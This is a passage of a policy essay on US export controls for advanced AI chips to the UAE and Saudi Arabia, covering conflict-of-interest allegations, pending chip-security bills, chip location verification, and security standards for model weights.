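The dispute has also reached the courts. *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (Henderson, 2026) reports that a shareholder in Circle, which issues a competing digital currency, has accused Trump and World Liberty of profiting illegally from $2 billion in UAE-linked deals. The suit relies on the Constitution's ban on federal officeholders accepting payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. *Donald Trump's violations of the Constitution's Emoluments Clauses* (2026), by the Washington watchdog group CREW, also argues that he is breaking that ban. Similar suits in his first term ended without a final ruling on the question because he left office.

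Everyone accused denies wrongdoing. World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, called any link between the deal and the chip decisions "100% false" and said neither Trump nor Witkoff had a role in the deal. Trump told reporters "I don't know about it" and said his sons were handling the business, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). The White House said Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and there were no conflicts of interest. A person close to Witkoff told the Inquirer that Witkoff had been briefed on the G42 negotiations but took no part in them. The company and the White House repeated their denials in November, when another Democratic lawmaker questioned the timing, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

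The timing is suggestive but does not prove that the money influenced a decision. Humain received the same first allowance as G42 on the same day and has no known stake in World Liberty, though a Saudi developer's subsidiary has licensing deals with the Trump Organization. The administration also had its own reasons to want American chips in the Gulf. But only the UAE received the July exemption, and the president's family can still profit even though his assets are in a trust run by his children.

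The suspicion could make the UAE's terms less durable even if the allegations are false. A later administration could order a review and reopen the terms on the grounds that the decision looked improper, without having to prove bribery. According to Just Security, the July rule may also be vulnerable if the leadership in Washington changes. The UAE's best protection would be to publish independent audits of G42's data centres, which would give its American supporters a reason for the access that has nothing to do with the president's family.

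### What Congress has done

Congress could make some security terms last longer by putting them into law. It would usually do this through the defence bill, because it passes one every year. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) appeared on 8 December 2026. It includes language from three chip bills, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Both houses still had to pass it and the president had to sign it.

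| Bill | What its sponsors want it to do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make exporters use a method of checking where their AI chips are | Some language in the defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries | Some language in the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American controls on chip-making equipment | Some language in the defence bill |
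| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license the renting of chips | Passed the House in January; not law |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over buyers in China and other adversaries | Negotiators dropped it from the previous defence bill in December 2025 |

None of these bills deals mainly with the Gulf, and Congress does not appear to have passed any law since 2025 that sets terms for chips going to the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Israel. But the Chip Security Act would affect all three. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to any foreign country, whether or not the buyer needs a licence. If the final law keeps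 that wording, G42 and Israeli companies will have a security duty that BIS cannot waive by changing their export status.

The duty could turn out to be light. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as possible methods, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits, so a smuggler could move the chips back before the inspector arrived.

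Location checks would be harder to cheat. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Neither can travel faster than light. Shenzhen is about 6,800 kilometres from Riyadh, so a chip smuggled there would need at least about 45 milliseconds to answer a Riyadh server, while a chip in Riyadh could answer in a few milliseconds. Like a count of the chips, this method would not detect remote access or the theft of model weights.

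The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Roll Call reports that another industry group argued the bill would make foreign customers distrust American products. Gulf governments that want AI sovereignty may well dislike a chip that reports its location to a foreign company, though they would probably still prefer it to no chip.

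### What the midterms change

The Congress elected in the midterms of 3 November 2026 takes office on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, so supporters of the Remote Access Security Act would have to start again.

BIS writes export rules and answers to the president, whichever party controls Congress. He could veto a law withdrawing the UAE's new status, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. A new majority can change the amount of scrutiny much faster, because committee chairs can demand records of how officials reached the July decision and hold hearings before G42's approval expires in April. Democrats have made most of the allegations about World Liberty, so such an inquiry is much more likely in a chamber they control. Support for stricter controls on China depends less on party. Members of both parties backed them in November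 after the scrutiny of Jensen Huang, according to IBTimes' *Bipartisan Efforts To Restrict Chinese Access To Advanced AI Tech* (2026).

### Will partners hold back?

Doubts about Washington could block a security standard in the following way.

1. A partner will accept lasting security duties only in return for lasting access to chips.
2. American officials can withdraw that access quickly.
3. So no partner will accept lasting duties.

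The second premise is largely true, though officials cannot easily take back chips that have already arrived. The first is too strong, since G42 gave up its Huawei equipment before it had any assured supply of American chips, and Humain accepted conditions for a single batch. Even a few years of access can earn a large data centre enough to pay for encryption and audits.

The risk that Washington will change its rules matters more when a partner takes a step it cannot reverse. American officials want G42 to become an American company, and the UAE could not easily regain control once it had sold a majority. In return, the UAE would get an approval that BIS could withdraw with a new rule, so it has reason to delay the sale. BIS could make the exchange fairer by approving G42 for several years, provided it passed regular audits, and by publishing its grounds for ending the approval. A later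 administration could still change those terms, but it would have to do so openly.

### A standard that Washington does not require at home

A Gulf official could also object that the United States has no right to demand a security standard for model weights that it does not impose on its own companies. The official would be right that no federal law sets a minimum level of protection for weights in commercial data centres. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for securing unreleased weights, but it lets them choose the level of protection.

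*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI. None is law, and none appears to require companies to secure model weights at sites abroad. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A regulator might use either power to ask how a company guards its weights in Abu Dhabi, but would not have to.

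Washington can still ask for more abroad than it requires at home. Export conditions are often stricter than domestic law because the risk is different. A company in Texas can buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, but American police can search its building and American courts can jail its staff. Neither is possible in Riyadh, where the host government may want the model weights. It is therefore reasonable to require that a decryption key for a data centre there be held in the United States, even if a data centre in Virginia does not need the same condition.

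The UAE has accepted unequal terms before. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it gave up uranium enrichment, which American companies do in the United States, and was promised that no other country in the Middle East would get better terms. The 2026 Saudi agreement does not ban enrichment, so the UAE now has grounds to ask for changes to its own. Gulf governments may care more about whether their neighbours get an easier security standard than about whether the standard also applies in the United States.

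The difference in risk justifies only some extra requirements. American officials can fairly demand additional protection against the host government at sites abroad, but protection against foreign hackers has to be equally good at home and abroad. Chinese hackers threaten a data centre in Virginia as much as one in Abu Dhabi, so raising the Emirati site to SL4 while an American site with the same model stays at SL3 would do little to keep them from getting the weights. Even without a new law, the US government could start by requiring the AI companies whose models it buys to protect all their sites equally well against foreign hackers.
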